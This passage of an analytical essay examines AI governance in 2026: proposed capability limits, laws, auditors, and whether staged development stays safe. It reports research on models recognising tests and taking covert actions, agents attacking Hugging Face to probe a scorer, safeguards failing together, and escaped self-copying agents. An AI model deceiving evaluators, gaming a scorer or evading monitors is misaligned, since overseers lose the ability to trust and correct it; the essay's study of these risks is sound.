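Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes two principles that OpenAI proposed for shared standards. The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can rise as human abilities and confidence in safety grow. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and said it would publish its own scores over time. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI wants the criteria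 for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing.

Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one did not. Anthropic outlined answers to the last two questions, with inspectors and a power to block, but it also left the thresholds open. OpenAI's contribution is a common measure, perplexity. If every developer published comparable scores, each could see roughly how far the others had got, which would raise *d*. Perplexity is an imperfect choice because it depends on the text used for testing, and a model can become much better at acting on its own without becoming better at predicting text. OpenAI says that other evaluations should accompany it.

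Asking for a law is weak evidence that a company would pause alone. In the game, a fine on both developers cuts each one's loss from 4 to 1, so even a developer that would never pause alone should want it. Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because the company acted before it had any assurance about its rivals. But Tech Trenches notes that the prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay to pretraining of "more than a month", evidently the same one. The essay therefore announced to the public what Anthropic had already told investors, and was not evidence of a new response to the events of November. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they cannot check how much time the company gave up.

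### What could bind a company that writes its own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. It lets them change the framework if they publish the new version and a justification. The law can therefore punish a company for breaking its own framework but not for weakening it first. Anthropic meets such requirements through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin complains that this document is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

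The fine is also small. Anthropic's share offering raised about 81,000 times the maximum for one violation. In the game, a penalty has to exceed the gain from proceeding, and a regulator that misses some breaches needs a larger one. If it catches one breach in ten, the fine must be above 10 to have the effect of a certain fine above 1. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the penalty required, since it allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover on the makers of general-purpose models. A power to block training, as Amodei proposes, would not require officials to estimate the right fine, but they would have to know that the training was about to happen.

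Auditors can supply some of that knowledge. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared internal data and let its researchers answer questions. It also had the right to redact, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR was allowed to say so. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Openness does carry that risk, but an auditor who reported confidentially to a regulator would largely avoid it.

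Evaluators who work inside the company every day would see more than an occasional auditor would. They could notice whether the company started using a model for research on day 3 instead of day 15, which no outsider can see now. But they depend on the company for access, and they can only report what they find. If nobody can act on their reports, they can influence the company mainly by embarrassing it.

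Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It supports internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking voluntary pledges is enough to endanger the public.

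| Device | Would it reveal a breach? | Would it make a breach costly? | Can the company escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state law | Partly, through published frameworks and reports | A little | Yes, by changing its framework first |
| Auditors chosen by the company | Often, but with redactions | Through bad publicity | Yes, by limiting access |
| Embedded evaluators | Probably, if access is full | Through bad publicity | Yes, unless a law requires them |
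| White House accord | Partly, through auditors | Through bad publicity | Yes |
| Licensing law with power to block | Yes, if inspectors are inside | Yes | Only by changing the law |

Securities law already helps make companies' statements credible. Anthropic made its most candid admissions of the autumn in filings to investors, where a false statement can bring lawsuits. These included its failure to notice acceleration in time, the delay to pretraining and the crossing of its research threshold. But the law covers only what matters to investors, who may care more about Anthropic losing its lead than about dangers to other people.

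Companies help write the laws that would bind them. In October a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked, and safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. According to Mowshowitz, it would have overridden significant parts of state law and set a very high bar before the federal government could block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company promised to rewrite part of it. Six weeks later Amodei was asking for federal minimums that states could exceed. Public criticism seems to have changed Anthropic's position, so it can serve as a commitment device of sorts, though an unpredictable one.

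A government can also change its mind, as the one in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example does. Trump has warned that strict rules would slow American progress and let China catch up, and a future Congress could loosen a licensing law for the same reason just when it began to constrain developers.

Kydland and Prescott recommended making rules slow to change, and suggested that new economic rules might take effect only after two years. A developer could adopt a version of this without legislation. It could promise that stricter rules will apply at once and looser ones only after a year's notice, and give its outside trustees a veto over any exception. The company could then no longer relax its policy quickly when it found that a safeguard was useless, which is a real loss under Quinn's approach. In return, staff, rivals and regulators would have a year to object. Under version 3.4,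 Anthropic has to consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it can publish a looser policy on the day that policy takes effect.

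## Existential stakes: where learning by small steps stops working

Laws, auditors and waiting periods would all slow the developers down, and a company whose small steps have gone well can fairly ask why it should accept them. Critics answer that a good record is a poor guide to the next step. Their argument has four parts:

1. Staged strategy works because people see an error, survive it and correct it before they take the next step.
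2. Above some level of ability, an AI system could cause an error that nobody sees in time or that nobody can undo.
3. A developer cannot tell beforehand which step will take it to that level.
4. Past success with small steps is therefore weak evidence that the next one is safe.

Nobody has shown that such a level exists or how near it is, but the argument requires only a realistic chance that one of the next few models will reach it.

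### Mistakes that a company can take back

On 23 April 1985 Coca-Cola replaced the recipe of its main drink with a sweeter one that had beaten it in taste tests with nearly 200,000 people. Calls to its complaint line rose from about 400 a day to 1,500, and 79 days later the company brought the old drink back. Customers complained at once, the loss was small for a company of that size, and Coca-Cola still had the old recipe.

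In 1956 the Brazilian geneticist Warwick Kerr imported African honeybees to breed a bee suited to the tropics. The next year a visiting beekeeper removed the screens that kept the queens in their hives, and 26 swarms escaped. Their descendants spread through South and Central America and reached Texas in 1990. Kerr recognized the error, survived it, and later worked on breeding gentler bees, but he could not undo the escape.

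A developer can withdraw a faulty model that runs only on its own computers, as Coca-Cola withdrew new Coke. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. An agent that had copied itself onto machines outside the developer's control would be more like the bees, because it could go on working whatever the developer learned. The July attack on Hugging Face fell between these cases. OpenAI's agents reached another company's servers, but the models still ran on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could shut them down.

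The first claim is therefore sound but slightly overstated, since a company can also learn from near-misses and from other people's disasters, as airlines do. Frontier developers have fewer such cases to learn from because few others have built anything comparable.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Developers learn about a new model largely by testing it, which works only if the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell when it is being tested.

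In May 2025 a team that included the head of Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, asked several models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into those from tests and those from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. People scored 0.92.

That September, Apollo and OpenAI reported that they had tried to reduce deception in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, by training them to reason about a set of rules against it before acting. Covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13 per cent of cases to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be taking a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if a model thought it was in a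 test and more common if it did not. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

Later models remarked more often that they might be in a test. Apollo found such remarks in 58 per cent of its trials of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, released less than two months earlier. In February 2026 it tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and saw so many of these remarks that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

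When a model knows it is being tested, a pass is less informative, and this effect will probably grow as models improve. The evidence does not show that the models were hiding anything dangerous, since a model may notice a test and still behave as well as it would anywhere else. Awareness also does not always make a model look safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and did so to find clues about the scorer. Developers can build tests from real conversations, which are harder to recognise as tests, but this is difficult for rare and dangerous situations that have not yet come up.

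### Safeguards that fail together

OpenAI combines several safeguards, including training, testing, monitoring and enforcement, so that one can catch what another misses. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, calls this sensible but worries that the safeguards could fail together, because "in a crisis, all relevant correlations go to 1". For example, a model that can fool the tests has much of the skill it needs to fool the monitors.

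Suppose four safeguards each miss one dangerous failure in ten. If their misses are independent, all four will miss only one in 10,000. If any model that gets past one also gets past the rest, they will miss one in ten, and the last three will add nothing. The true rate is presumably somewhere in between. Mowshowitz thinks that when the stakes are high, the extra layers are worth perhaps one more chance rather than four.

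This explains how an error could go unseen. There is no direct evidence that such an error could also be impossible to undo, since every AI failure so far has been recoverable. An escaped system would need electricity, chips and repairs, which people supply. It could defeat a determined effort to switch it off only if it were much more capable than the agents of July 2026 or had made itself too useful to remove.

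Mowshowitz also describes how people could permanently lose control to AI systems without any accident. Businesses and governments hand over one decision after another because each handover works better than keeping a person involved, until people no longer have the means to take control back. This resembles strategic drift on the scale of a society, and a developer looking for a single dangerous step would not find one.

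### Steady progress and sudden results

OpenAI responds to fears of a sudden change by saying that AI improves gradually, so each model prepares people for the next. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in what AI can do beneath the swings in public opinion. Glenn Lockwood, who works on large computer systems, adds in his notes on the essay that progress looks jagged up close and smooth from a distance.

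Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's assumption is far too strong. He lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible cases in which new things became possible fairly abruptly. None of these models caused the safeguards of its day to fail, so the list is weaker evidence than it seems. He worries mainly about a later change, in which greater ability could make safety methods stop working and failures more dangerous at about the same time.

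Steady progress can produce sudden results. Suppose breaking into a well-defended system takes 200 consecutive steps, and one mistake ends the attempt. The table shows the chance of success at different levels of reliability per step, for one agent and for 1,200 agents trying independently, roughly the number in the July attack.

| Reliability at each step | One agent succeeds | At least one of 1,200 succeeds |
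|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.004% | 4% |
| 96% | 0.03% | 29% |
| 97% | 0.2% | 93% |
| 98% | 1.8% | Almost certain |

When each agent's reliability rises from 95 to 97 per cent, a break-in goes from unlikely to probable. A modest increase in training could cause that change. On a benchmark that gives credit for individual steps, it would look like an ordinary two-point gain. In 2023 researchers at Stanford similarly found that many apparent leaps in language models' abilities disappeared when they gave credit for partial success instead of scoring all or nothing.

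The exact figures mean little, because real agents can retry after a mistake and real defences vary in difficulty. The example also gives some support to OpenAI's side. At 95 per cent, agents would fail about 28,000 times on average for each success, so a company watching for failed attempts would have plenty of warning. But the warning also has to reach the people in charge, and at OpenAI in July it did not.

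### How fast AI is speeding up its own development

A dangerous step would be easier to recognise if the steps stayed the same size. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. That share is a weak measure of pace, because much code is routine. Anthropic later estimated, using its own models as raters, that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's figures and concluded that Claude could be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027.

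METR made a more independent estimate after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. On an index that combines many benchmark scores, models since October 2025 had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. They attributed most of it to the use of AI in research, mainly as an assistant to people, and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year. They had limited confidence in that last conclusion because they had changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times.

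Critics doubt these figures for different reasons. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts imply. At an 80 per cent success rate, the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted.

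Others think Anthropic has understated the acceleration. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public it had not exceeded a factor of two overall, but the private version of its August risk report added that it "seems plausible" the company had. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration.

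Even honest estimates can be wrong. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but there is little reason to think people have become better at judging how much the tools help.

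If Naam's evidence holds up, a dangerous level is probably further away and developers have more time to prepare, but the evidence does not help them recognise that level when they reach it. Several well-informed people have misjudged even the current pace of progress. METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. If progress has doubled in pace, a company that still releases a model every three months is taking steps twice as large, though no one decided that it should.

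### What ten safe steps prove

Suppose a developer has taken ten steps without a disaster. If every step carries the same unknown risk, that record is reassuring. When people start with no idea how large the risk is, a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of disaster on the next step at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* safe steps. That is one in 12 after ten steps and about one in 100 after a hundred.

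Now suppose instead that there is a 50 per cent chance that a dangerous level exists and that, if it does, it is equally likely to be at any of twenty steps. At the start, the risk at each step is 2.5 per cent. Ten safe steps raise the chance that no dangerous level exists from 50 to 67 per cent, which is encouraging about the series as a whole. But they also raise the risk at the eleventh step to 3.3 per cent, because ruling out ten possible locations makes each remaining one more likely.

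A clean safety record is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the next step resembles the previous ones. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that its earlier models had been safe mainly because they were too weak to do severe harm. Steps taken with those models would have gone well under either assumption, so they are not evidence for one over the other. Steps taken since then, with models that can break into well-defended systems, are better evidence, but there have been few of them and several went wrong.

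This supports a limited version of the fourth claim. The record is good evidence about ordinary product faults, which are most of what developers have to fix, but weak evidence about a new kind of step.

### Warnings, pauses and other plans

Defenders of gradual development can point out that the failures of 2026 were visible and survivable, and that people acted on them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the incidents warning shots. He described a statement signed afterwards by some 1,337 people at the main Western AI companies, including chief scientists and founders. The statement asked the American government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI paused its training twice, and both companies asked for laws that would bind them. Such warnings clearly make the world safer.

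It is unclear how many more warnings to expect. People hear only about the failures that somebody detects, so a year of visible incidents does not show whether there were several others or none. Undetected failures are harder to dismiss when models can recognise tests. The July agents also left an enormous written record of what they were doing, and more capable agents might not.

Stopping would have its own risks. Amodei argues that authoritarian states would take the lead and that patients would wait longer for cures. If companies kept buying chips during a pause but trained no new models, the first training run afterward could also be many times bigger than the last one before it, which is the kind of jump staged release is meant to avoid. A pause that also limited chips would not have this effect, but it would be harder to agree on. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would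 favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. His answer would show whether he objects only to stopping alone or thinks the benefits of continuing outweigh the dangers even when no rival can gain.

The reply that is hardest to answer is that nobody has a better source of evidence. Theory did not predict how language models would behave, and caution based on theory can be wrong for years. Mowshowitz largely accepts this. He thinks releasing models currently helps on balance, although he regards OpenAI's reasons as mainly commercial and the safety case for the same policy as "essentially a coincidence". He adds the condition that a company should use release partly "to figure out when to stop". He also thinks a developer can move faster when it lets only a small group use a model, because it then has better options if something goes wrong than it would after releasing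 the model to everyone.

But evidence isn't strong just because nothing better is available. A mountaineer who can test a snow bridge only by walking on it has reason to use a rope or look for another route. Developers have some similar options, such as studying their existing models, attacking their own defences and getting better at reading what goes on inside a model. These methods are slower and don't reveal everything about a stronger model, so at some point somebody still has to build it to learn the rest.

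### Whether careful choices are enough

In his November essay, Amodei answers the argument by saying that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He denies that the danger is a fixed probability, a roll of "grim cosmic dice", and writes that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small".

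Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He grants that it contains an important truth, since developers can certainly make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he sees no explanation of why Amodei expects the same to hold for far more capable systems, and he asks for a much better safety case, a reasoned argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe. He also expects competition to undo good choices, because once a person checking each decision no longer adds anything, companies that keep one will lose business to companies that don't.

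Amodei is right that the risks depend on choices, which counts against treating catastrophe as settled. But a developer can only make the right choices if it can tell when they are sufficient, and that is harder to judge when a model recognises tests and the pace of progress surprises its builders. Amodei could answer Mowshowitz by publishing the safety case or by naming a result that would convince him that Anthropic could not build the next model safely. Mowshowitz has good reasons to doubt Amodei's confidence, but they do not establish his view that very fast progress would probably kill everyone. That would take a separate argument about what the resulting systems would do.

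### Small steps inside fixed limits

Some proposals would let developers keep learning by small steps wherever they can correct an error, but set a few fixed limits to rule out steps they might not be able to reverse. Examples include OpenAI's idea of limits on superintelligence that rise with confidence, and Amodei's waiting period before a much more capable model may work on its successors.

A limit is useful only if it concerns something people can observe before the step. Limits on a model's abilities depend on tests, which the model may recognise. Computing power, calendar time and a model's permissions are easier to check, but they are crude. A cap on computing power alone would probably not have prevented the acceleration at Anthropic, since METR found that growth in training compute did not cause it. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover developers that train models with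 more than 10^25 operations and have large AI revenues or research budgets. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic expects the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall, so it wants to review the criteria every year and eventually base them on ability. The criteria would then depend on tests that a model may recognise.

It is also unclear who should set the limits. A company that sets its own limits can change them. Companies that set them jointly may break competition law, and *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises them on reducing that risk. Under Anthropic's framework, a government agency could block or withdraw a model, much as American aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Common Dreams reported that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders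 want Congress itself to set one limit by permanently outlawing superintelligent AI. Such a ban would be harder to loosen quietly than an agency's rule, but Congress would have to define superintelligence in terms that an inspector could apply to an unfinished model.

Amodei doubts that governments can act in time. In June he compared the political system to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. Officials would also need to know what the companies know. METR's full report on Anthropic ran to about 100 pages, but the public has seen only a redacted version. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the rest.
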